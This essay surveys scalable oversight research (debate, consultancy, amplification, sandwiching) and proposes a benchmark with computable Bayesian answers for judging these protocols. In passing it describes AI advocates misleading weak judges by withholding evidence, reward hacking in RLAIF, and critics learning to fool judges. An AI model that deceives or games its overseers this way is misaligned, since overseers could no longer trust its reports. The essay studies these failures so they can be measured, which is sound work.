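# Testing scalable oversight protocols on tasks with a known ideal answer

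## What is being tested, and why the right answer is usually missing

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising an AI system with a less capable overseer, either a person or a smaller model that people have more reason to trust. These methods are needed because of a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI systems in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers that rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, therefore look for supervision that stays reliable after models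 reach roughly human performance, including when a model knows things its overseers don't or is trying to mislead them.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network as examples of tasks that are hard to judge. A person might be able to judge an economic policy by looking at growth several years later, but that feedback is very slow to train on, and no single person can take in enough of the detail to judge the decision when it is made.

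### Debate, consultancy and amplification

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure that sets who speaks, who sees what and who decides. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's equally. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice argues that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport problem or its solution, because each debater had a reason to raise what the other had left out. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting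 a lie in such a game, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

Michael and colleagues tested debate with human debaters. Both debaters could read a science fiction story, averaging about 28,000 characters, that the judge had never seen. One defended the correct answer to a question about the story and the other defended a wrong one. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The debaters' scores rose with the probability that the judge finally put on their own answer, so the debater with the wrong answer did best when the judge ended up confidently mistaken. The judge's score rose with the probability they put on the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round.

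Consultancy is debate without the opponent. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced as a baseline for debate, a single consultant with access to the story defends one of the two answers, chosen at random, and the judge asks questions until ready to decide. The consultant gets twice the characters per turn, so the judge can read as much per round as in a debate. The judge still wants the correct answer, but the consultant wants the judge to accept the assigned one, and nobody else can point out what the consultant leaves out. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person has to rate an expert who can't be trusted or checked. It may be too harsh. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse. Some versions let the consultant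 choose its answer instead.

Amplification has no debater or consultant whose reward depends on what the judge concludes. In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, a human overseer might want to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design document but be unable to take in the whole document. The overseer splits the question into smaller ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the overseer combines the replies. The model then trains to reproduce the combined answer, which makes its copies somewhat more useful in the next round. The copies know about the pieces, but the overseer decides what to ask and how the pieces fit together, so an overseer who splits the question badly will train the model on a bad answer. Christiano and colleagues tried the scheme on toy computations with a hand-written program in the overseer's place, and they acknowledge that this leaves open whether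 people can break up interesting real questions.

### Questions with an answer key

To find out whether a protocol works, a tester has to know when the judge reached the right conclusion, but the protocols are meant for questions where nobody can tell. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, defines the tasks that need scalable oversight as those where people struggle to evaluate how well the AI has done. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes the aim as doing better on things where we don't know what doing better would mean.

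The usual way around this is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* in 2021. The tester picks a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group has to get good work out of the model without help from the more capable group, whose judgments then serve as the standard. Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model trained on a great deal of both medical research and uninformed writing about illness. People with no medical training would try to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or medical textbooks, and clinicians would then grade the result.

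Because experts are expensive, most experiments use an answer key instead. Bowman and colleagues did this in an early sandwiching experiment, with multiple-choice exam questions and the QuALITY reading-comprehension set. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, though reading one of the stories normally takes 15 to 30 minutes. On each task, one of the five participants did far better without the model than the other four (84% correct against 57% on the exam questions, 89% against 49% on the stories) and also beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues left both out of the analysis because someone who outperforms the model can't represent a weaker overseer.

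A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested an easy way to produce non-experts: take people who could do the task, then give them too little time or withhold some relevant facts. The five-minute limit uses the first method, and Michael and colleagues used the second when they hid the story from the judge. Hiding the story creates a clean gap in knowledge, but the "stronger system" is then stronger only because it has read the story, which is a narrower advantage than the one that worries people about future AI.

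Cotra also asked what happens once a model is better than every human at a task, so that no expert group can serve as the standard. She guessed that techniques that had worked across several domains, and for people at several levels of ability, would probably keep working as models moved from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. This is a reasonable extrapolation for a small step, but a sandwiching experiment can't test it.

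Even for easy questions, an answer key can show whether the judge was right, but not how often the judge could have been right. Bowman and colleagues note that dropping the experts makes it harder to measure the best achievable performance. In the debates over hidden stories, for example, judges picked the correct answer 84% of the time. A perfect reasoner with the same arguments and quotations might also have reached 84%, which would mean the debaters failed to bring out enough of the story, or it might have reached 97%, which would mean the judges wasted good evidence. These problems need different fixes, but nobody can compute the perfect reasoner's score, because nobody can say exactly how strongly a given quotation from a short story supports a given answer.

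### Evidence with known odds

Experimental economists face a similar problem when they test whether a market pools information scattered among its traders. Nobody knows what a real company's shares are worth, so it is hard to tell whether their price is right. Economists therefore run experiments in which they set the uncertainty themselves. The experimenter draws a hidden state at random, using odds they have chosen, and then hands out signals, which are pieces of evidence drawn from a known probability distribution that depends on the state. Because the experimenter knows all the odds, they can calculate the best possible conclusion from any set of signals.

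Say that a machine is either faulty or sound. The probability of each state before any evidence arrives is the prior, and here it is even, 0.5 and 0.5. A sensor gives the right reading 70% of the time whichever state the machine is in, and it reads "faulty". The probability after taking the evidence into account is the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives it:

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{reading}) = \frac{P(\text{reading} \mid \text{faulty})\,P(\text{faulty})}{P(\text{reading} \mid \text{faulty})\,P(\text{faulty}) + P(\text{reading} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})}$$

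With these numbers it comes to 0.7 × 0.5 divided by (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 0.70. If a second sensor of the same quality also reads "faulty", the posterior is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. If the second sensor reads "sound", the two cancel and the posterior goes back to 0.5. (All this assumes that the sensors err independently. A second sensor that merely copied the first would add nothing, and the posterior would stay at 0.70.)

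0.845 is also the highest accuracy any protocol can reach when both readings are "faulty", because the evidence to do better doesn't exist. Someone who answers "faulty" every time they see two such readings will be wrong in about 15 cases out of 100, and a tester with only an answer key would count those cases as mistakes.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, built tasks of this kind for language models. In one task, three AI agents each see a private sensor reading that is 70% reliable and an inspection result that they all share. Chu and Shen go through all 32 possible patterns of evidence, weight each by its exact probability, and compare the team's final forecast with the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the agents' combined evidence, so no human expert has to supply the ideal answer. The agents are all on the same side, though, so none gains by misleading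 the one who makes the forecast.

### Three different standards for one judge

In an experiment with designed signals, the tester can know the true state. The tester can also compute the full-information posterior, which is the probability Bayes' rule assigns to an answer given every signal in the experiment. The transcript posterior is the probability it assigns given only what the judge saw and how the advocates choose what to say. The two posteriors can be far apart.

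Suppose a machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and a consultant has three independent readings of it, each correct 70% of the time. Two readings are "sound" and one is "faulty". Given all three, the probability that the machine is faulty is 0.30, because one "sound" reading cancels the "faulty" one and leaves a single "sound" reading. The consultant, however, has been randomly assigned to argue for "faulty" and can show the judge exactly one reading, which can't be forged, so the consultant shows the "faulty" one.

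If the consultant had picked a reading at random, the judge should put the probability that the machine is faulty at 0.70. But a judge who knows that the consultant will produce a "faulty" reading whenever there is one should be less confident. The consultant has at least one "faulty" reading out of three with probability 0.973 if the machine is faulty and 0.657 if it is sound, so the transcript posterior is 0.973 / (0.973 + 0.657), or about 0.60.

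Now say the judge answers "faulty" and the machine really is faulty. An answer key marks this correct, but the judge was lucky: anyone who had seen all three readings would have bet the other way. With these three readings the machine is in fact sound seven times out of ten. In those cases the judge gives the same answer for the same reason and gets marked wrong, despite having drawn the best conclusion that the transcript allowed. The fault lies with the protocol, which kept two of the three readings out of sight. (A judge who reports 0.70 has made an additional mistake, by forgetting who chose the reading.)

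### Where the idea stands

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has come close to asking for this kind of work. In 2025 it launched a fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. One of the fund's research agendas, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, invited researchers to apply information design to AI. Information design is the branch of economic theory that studies how people with different aims reveal or withhold what they know, and how who knows what affects the outcome. The agenda asked how an AI with its own objective would choose what to reveal in a debate, and under what assumptions debate would then fail. It suggested using models of cheap talk, where messages are free to send and can't be checked, and models of verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold evidence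 but can't forge it. Its questions on information design call for theoretical models and mechanisms and don't mention laboratory tests. Applications have since closed.

So far the grants have produced mainly theory. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which one of the grants supported, works through an example of scalable oversight in which a weak AI monitor can see how biased a stronger AI is but can't see the state of the world. The human wants the stronger AI's action to match the state, and the human's loss is the square of any gap between them. If the monitor has its own bias of size *w* and can set the stronger AI's rewards freely, the stronger AI ends up serving the monitor's bias and the human's loss is always *w*². Restricting the monitor to a carefully built menu of reward schedules brings the loss to zero, even if the human knows only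 an upper limit on *w*. It's a neat result about incentives, but nobody in the model tries to persuade the monitor of anything, so the model has no counterpart to a judge weighing what two debaters have said. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) and *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) are closer to that situation, but they too are mainly theory.

Most oversight experiments still report how often the judge was right. The survey of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeatedly describes results as a change in judge accuracy or the lack of one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* covers only domains where answers can be verified, and openly presents this as a test of a narrower prerequisite. Few experiments compute an ideal posterior. Chu and Shen compute one, but their experiment has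 no advocates. An experiment with both advocates who want to win and a judge whose best possible belief the tester can calculate is still largely a proposal.

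## What existing debate and consultancy experiments measure

Researchers testing an oversight protocol must first decide what counts as the right answer, and what their results can mean depends largely on that choice. Most have relied on either agreement among careful readers or a computer program that checks the answer. A few have written the true and false statements themselves.

### Stories that the judge can't read

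In the story debates of Michael and colleagues, the right answer was the one that careful readers agreed on. The questions came from the hard part of QuALITY, where everyone who read the story without a time limit picked the correct answer and most people who had only 45 seconds with it picked a wrong one. Because the stories are fiction, judges could rarely know the answer from elsewhere. In 91% of the debates, they started with probabilities between 45% and 55%, so nearly everything they came to believe came from the transcript.

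Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. The debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team. When GPT-4 argued instead, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared. Michael and colleagues thought that GPT-4 might not yet be good enough at deceiving a judge, or at exposing a deception, for an opponent to matter.

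AI debaters soon did better. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden story and verified quotations, and had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and submit the most persuasive one. Debate and consultancy transcripts had the same 900-word limit, so any advantage for debate couldn't come simply from giving the judge more to read.

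| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 93% | not tested |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advocates were. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, because the extra skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. This is probably the most encouraging result for debate in this line of work, since training advocates to win would make them more persuasive.

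It's less clear how much of the benefit comes from arguing. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks. In three, the judge couldn't see an article that the debaters could. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw and was usually just a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on the hidden-article tasks, the other text tasks and the image tasks. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only on the hidden-article tasks, and even there it didn't help the weakest judge. On the other text tasks, judges of middling strength gained little or nothing from debate, and a judge as strong as the debaters did worse than it did alone.

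Much of what the hidden-story experiments measure may be retrieval, since the debaters find the relevant passages and show them to a judge who can't read the story. Kenton and colleagues point to a side experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Retrieval is useful, but the case for debate is supposed to rest on lies being harder to tell than to refute, and an experiment doesn't test that if the judge only needs the right passage.

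### Problems that a program can check

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tests debate with a judge that is weaker than the debaters but sees the same information. A "proposer" model solves either a programming-contest problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. A critic, which is a second copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees with the solution and argues for its view. The judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect, and test cases or a hidden target grid show whether the label is right. The paper compares this setup with a consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic.

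The experiment scores judges by macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy. One of the proposers can solve about 74% of the programming problems, so a judge that approved everything it wrote would be about 74% accurate without distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. The F1 score for the label "correct" combines the fraction of approved solutions that are correct with the fraction of correct solutions that the judge approved. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for the label "incorrect". The judge that approves everything scores 0.85 on the first label and 0 on the second, for an average of about 0.42.

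Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of debater and judge and had no effect in the other two. One of the gains shrank to 7 points under a simpler judge prompt. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling good solutions from bad ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic had no such advantage and the judge tended to summarise the critic instead of checking. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy and in 31% under debate. As the paper acknowledges, these differences are only a plausible explanation, because there were just five pairings. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement rather than later rebuttals.

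Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe one success in detail in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments. The problem was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's code ruled out only values of *s* below *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without the critic, the judge went through the sample inputs and approved the code. After the critic stated the real minimum, the judge worked through a case with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the sum has to be at least 5, and rejected the code. The critic had reduced the question to simple arithmetic, so the judge didn't have to be good at programming contests to answer it.

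### Judges who start out wrong

Judges in the story experiments begin with almost no opinion, which makes testing easier but is unlike most real supervision. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, balances its judges so that about half begin with a true background belief and half with a false one. The questions concern ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For instance, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to accept the false claim that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Each person chooses between a true and a false statement, reads a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chooses again. The experimenters wrote the statements and no domain experts checked them, so the answer key is less reliable than a set of test cases.

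Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The rise is statistically significant, but the different starting points may exaggerate debate's benefit. A group that starts below 50% will improve somewhat if unsure people simply guess again, but this would not have helped the consultancy group, which started above 50%. An earlier experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judged claims about COVID-19, avoids this problem because both groups started above 60%. Accuracy there went from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

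The AI judges in the October experiment received their background beliefs through instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy after a debate rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with false beliefs, so both groups moved slightly further toward what they already thought. These changes partly cancelled out, and average accuracy barely moved (52.3% to 50.8%). Consultancy moved both groups away from their beliefs, with accuracy falling from 92% to 75% for true beliefs and rising from 11% to 21% for false ones. Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro with false beliefs, for example, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate. These numbers are hard to interpret because the judges were instructed both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons.

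### Judge accuracy or the advocate's incentive

Most of these experiments use consultancy as the baseline, and it matters a lot how the consultant's answer is chosen. In assigned consultancy, the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it thinks is correct. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the consultant chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions, and a judge who always agreed would have scored the same.

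Kenton and colleagues found that in open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. In open debate, where one debater picks its answer and the other has to oppose it, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. On the tasks with a hidden article, open consultancy still had higher overall accuracy because the wrong choices were rare. The order could easily reverse with a model that was wrong more often or had a reason to lie.

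Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, conclude that judge accuracy is the wrong metric. Their extreme example is OpenTrust, a protocol in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are truthful enough on easy questions that OpenTrust would beat most oversight protocols on accuracy, even though it involves no oversight. They also object to assigned consultancy as a baseline, because beating it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

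They propose to measure how much better an advocate does by telling the truth, which they call the agent score difference (ASD):

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\top} - \log p_{\bot}$$

Here $p_{\top}$ is the probability the judge puts on the true answer after an advocate argues for it, and $p_{\bot}$ is the probability the judge puts on the false answer after an advocate argues for that. The two needn't add up to 1, since they come from different conversations. If the judge believes a truthful advocate with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms.

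If those two numbers held for every question in an assigned consultancy, the judge would always side with the consultant and be right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The ASD would still be positive, because the consultant scores higher when arguing for the correct answer.

Accuracy and ASD can also rank protocols in opposite orders. Suppose a consultant chooses its own answer, is right on 90% of questions, and faces a judge who assigns probability 0.95 to whatever answer it argues for. Accuracy is 90%, but the ASD is log 0.95 − log 0.95 = 0. If the same questions go to a debate, and the judge assigns 0.8 to the correct answer in eight debates out of ten and 0.2 in the other two, accuracy falls to 80%. The ASD is log 4 in the eight debates the judge gets right and −log 4 in the two it gets wrong, which averages to about 0.83. Someone who needs answers now from a model that is usually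 right should prefer consultancy. Debate is better for training the next model, because consultancy would reward that model as much for lying as for telling the truth.

In a debate where identical debaters speak at the same time, the disagreement mostly goes away. The judge reads the same transcript whichever debater counts as the advocate, so $p_{\bot} = 1 - p_{\top}$ and the ASD is the log-odds the judge gives to the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, where only the advocates had a calculator. Debate had the highest ASD, and consultancy did worse than a judge who answered without help.

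A high ASD may partly reflect bad lying, though. The experimenter has to tell a model to argue for a false answer, and developers have trained current models to be honest. A model that learned to deceive for its own ends might lie much better. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on models lying reasonably well.

Training a model on a protocol is a more direct way to find out what the protocol rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) does this with mathematics problems that have checkable answers, using a weaker model as the judge. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's ratings replace human ones, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the rater's mistakes instead of solving the problems, which is called reward hacking. This happened quickly without a critic. When one was added, the judge stayed reliable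 throughout and the model reached a higher peak accuracy, recovering 45% of the performance gap. But the critic needed constraints, because it could also learn to win by fooling the judge.

### What the answer key leaves out

All these measures need an answer key, and a judge can match the key for bad reasons. Elasky and colleagues had this problem when they tried debates about mathematics. Models kept reaching correct final answers through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems that were only a few months old. If a critic correctly exposes such a step and the judge rejects the solution because of it, the judge is marked wrong.

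Some newer datasets record where the error is as well as whether there is one. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on what is wrong in the flawed ones. They then tested whether models could find the flaw the experts had found. This was hardest when an argument reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. On arguments that gave the right verdict on whether a piece of Python code works but misidentified the code's errors, the best model identified the flaw 40% of the time, and the human baseline was 26%. On the broader set of arguments about the same kind of code, the best model judged whether the verdict was right almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.97. The task itself may explain some of the difficulty, because the experts often disagreed about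 what the flaw was. Still, a debate experiment that records only verdicts can't distinguish a judge who understood the objection from one who only vaguely sensed a problem.

Scoring a judge against an answer key also doesn't show how much the judge already knew. In the October 2026 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 without assigned beliefs was right 85% of the time before reading any of the debate. A tester can detect this by asking for an answer first, but prior knowledge can also distort results in less obvious ways. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) revisited the exam questions from the sandwiching experiment of Bowman and colleagues, where people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. It found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This is consistent with people answering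 when they know the answer and deferring to the model when they don't. People using this strategy can outperform both the model and people working alone without evaluating the model's arguments, and their advantage shrinks as models become able to answer every question the person can.

Recchia and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on questions that participants would know little about. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on three questions out of four. In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with the model, and their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% by always agreeing with it. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly raise their overall accuracy, but it did help on the questions where the model was wrong.

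In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had about 20 minutes to research each question online, and half of them also got an AI-written list of things to check. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without. After the research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including its wrong ones. Confirmation bias would produce this result, because people who already expect the model to be right look for, and find, reasons to agree. Assigned consultancy is a poor test for this bias, because a judge who knows the consultant is wrong half the time has no particular reason to trust it.

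The last gap is that these experiments don't establish how well the best possible judge could have done. Khan and colleagues come closest to measuring this limit. Their AI judge was right 93% of the time when it could read the whole story and 76% of the time after a debate. Human judges reached 88% with debates, so the transcripts probably contained more information than the AI judges used. But 88% isn't the upper limit, and 93% isn't either, because no debate could quote the whole story.

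Without a computed limit on the accuracy that the transcripts allow, researchers have gone through judges' mistakes by hand. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of wrong verdicts the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and that in 33% the judge had stopped too early. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 logic problems, the judge had made the logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. In 6 of the 12 general-knowledge questions, the wording was ambiguous, so the answer key was open to dispute. Reading transcripts is a good way to find what went wrong in a particular debate, but it can't establish the best accuracy a judge could have reached.

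## Constructing a task whose ideal answer can be computed

For decades, economists have run experiments in which they choose the odds of the evidence and compare people with a computed ideal. For example, McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, tested how people who start with private information learn from a public statistic about everyone's actions, and compared them with "perfect Bayesians" in the same position.

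To construct such a task for an oversight protocol, an experimenter has to choose the possible states and their prior probabilities, the signals and their reliability, who sees what, what everyone knows about the setup, and a score, then compute the benchmarks, in roughly that order. An example with six signals is small enough to check with a calculator. Nobody seems to have run it as an experiment, so all its numbers come from arithmetic.

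### States and signals

The states must be mutually exclusive, and the experimenter must be able to draw one at random. The simplest choice is two states, A and B, which could be the faulty machine and the sound one, with a prior probability of 0.5 each. An uneven prior also works, but it lets a judge do well by always giving the more common answer, as with the programming problems where approving every solution was about 74% accurate.

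Each of the six signals favors the true state with probability 0.7 and the false state with probability 0.3, and the signals err independently. A signal for A therefore multiplies the odds on A by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a signal for B divides them by the same amount. If *k* of the six signals favor A, then 6 − *k* favor B, and cancelling them against each other leaves a net 2*k* − 6 signals for A. The full-information posterior is

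$$P(A \mid k) = \frac{(7/3)^{2k-6}}{1 + (7/3)^{2k-6}}$$

With four signals for A and two for B, the odds are (7/3)², or about 5.44 to 1, and the probability of A is 0.845.

The reliability of the signals determines how well the experiment can distinguish between protocols. At a reliability of 0.7, someone who sees all six signals and picks the likelier state is right 83.7% of the time. At 0.9 this rises to 99.1%, so a protocol could lose a lot of the evidence and still score very high. At 0.55 it falls to 59.3%, which is so close to guessing that even a large difference between protocols would be hard to detect.

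### Who sees what

In the example, every advocate sees all six signals and the judge sees none. Each advocate may show the judge up to three signals and can't forge any. Advocates show as many signals for their own side as the limit allows, and never one for the other side. (The economic theory of disclosure addresses whether self-interested advocates would do this. Software could also play the advocates, and the experiment would then test only the judge.) In the debate, one advocate argues for A and the other for B. In the consultancy, a coin flip decides which side the single advocate takes.

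| Signals for A | Chance of this draw | Probability of A given all six | What the judge sees in a debate | What a consultant for A shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 0.006 | 0 for A, 3 for B | nothing |
| 1 | 15.6% | 0.033 | 1 for A, 3 for B | 1 for A |
| 2 | 19.2% | 0.155 | 2 for A, 3 for B | 2 for A |
| 3 | 18.5% | 0.500 | 3 for A, 3 for B | 3 for A |
| 4 | 19.2% | 0.845 | 3 for A, 2 for B | 3 for A |
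| 5 | 15.6% | 0.967 | 3 for A, 1 for B | 3 for A |
| 6 | 5.9% | 0.994 | 3 for A, 0 for B | 3 for A |

Every draw leads to a different debate transcript, so a judge who knows the rules can always work out all six signals. But a consultant arguing for A shows the judge the same thing whether three, four, five or six signals favor A.

An experimenter could also give the judge some of the evidence directly. A judge who held one signal would be right 70% of the time without any help, so a protocol should get credit only for improving on that. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value a new signal adds as the best score achievable by combining it with an agent's existing decisions, minus the best score achievable from those decisions alone.

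### What everyone knows

The ideal answer is a fair standard only if the judge knows the prior, the number and reliability of the signals, the limit on how many an advocate can show, and how advocates choose among them. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can attribute a participant's poor score to bias only if a rational person with the same information could have found the better answer.

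Hullman and her co-authors give the example of a hypothetical study in which people use an AI system's predictions to decide whether to book flights. Participants see the details of each flight, the AI's prediction and a number described as its confidence. The researchers find that people follow wrong predictions more often when the AI also gives an explanation, and conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But nobody told the participants how often flights are delayed, and the confidence number doesn't account for what the AI predicted. Even a perfectly rational participant couldn't have worked out the chance of a delay, so it's unclear what they did wrong. The problem seems to be common. Of the 46 real studies of AI-assisted decisions that Hullman and her co-authors examined, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, and only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information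 in at least one condition.

An oversight experiment can easily go wrong in the same way. If the instructions don't mention that advocates pick the signals that suit them, a judge who takes three signals for A at face value hasn't clearly made a mistake. Even if the instructions do mention it, the judge may not have understood them. Hullman and colleagues point out that any test for a bias also tests whether participants understood the task.

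Telling the judge all this makes the experiment less realistic, because someone supervising a real AI system won't know its rule for choosing evidence. A real overseer therefore couldn't expect to reach the computed ideal. This seems acceptable in a first experiment, since without a stated rule there is no single transcript posterior to compare the judge with.

### A score that rewards honest probabilities

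The judge should report a probability rather than just pick A or B, and the scoring rule should reward honest reporting. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the standard definition of such rules in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

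Squared error, also known as the Brier score, is strictly proper. If the judge reports probability *r* for A, the error is (1 − *r*)² when A is true and *r*² when it is false, and lower is better. A judge who believes that A has probability *p* therefore expects an error of

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

The judge can't reduce *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the remaining uncertainty. The other term is zero only if the judge reports *r* = *p*. If the judge's belief is 0.7, an honest report has an expected error of 0.21, and a report of 1 has an expected error of 0.30.

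Some scores that look sensible reward exaggeration. If the experimenter instead uses the absolute difference between the report and the truth, the honest report of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while the exaggerated report of 1 has an expected error of 0.30. A judge who exaggerates is responding correctly to that score, so the experimenter can't treat the reports as beliefs or the exaggeration as overconfidence.

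Accuracy has a different weakness. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that it is proper, meaning the judge gains nothing by lying, but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 the forecast falls. A judge who believes 0.7 can report 0.51 or 0.99 and expect the same score.

The logarithmic score, which Chu and Shen used, is also strictly proper. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error, and assigning zero probability to something true gives an infinite loss. Chu and Shen gave invalid answers a fixed loss of about 13.8, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5. Squared error never exceeds 1, so a few careless answers can't dominate the average, which is probably an advantage with human judges. In the six-signal example, the protocols and judges rank in the same order under both scores.

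Experimenters should normally use the same score to pay the judge and to analyze the answers. Hullman and her co-authors allow an exception when a strictly proper score has already given the judge a reason to report their true beliefs. Experimenters can then calculate how well those beliefs would have done under a different score.

### The benchmarks and the two losses

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, propose thinking of every study as two experiments with the same setup, one with real participants and the other, on paper, with a rational agent. The rational agent knows the prior and the signal probabilities, updates by Bayes' rule and gives whatever answer has the best expected score. Its expected score with the signals is the rational-agent benchmark, $R_V$, and its expected score from the prior alone is the rational baseline, $R_\varnothing$.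 The difference between them is the value of information:

$$\Delta = R_V - R_\varnothing$$

These definitions assume that a higher score is better. With squared error, lower is better, so the value of information is the baseline error minus the benchmark error. In the six-signal example, a judge who knows only the prior reports 0.5 and has an error of 0.250. A judge who sees all six signals has an expected error of 0.107, so the value of information is 0.143. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests rescaling scores so that the baseline is 0 and the benchmark is 1. A judge's rescaled score is the share of the available improvement that the judge achieved.

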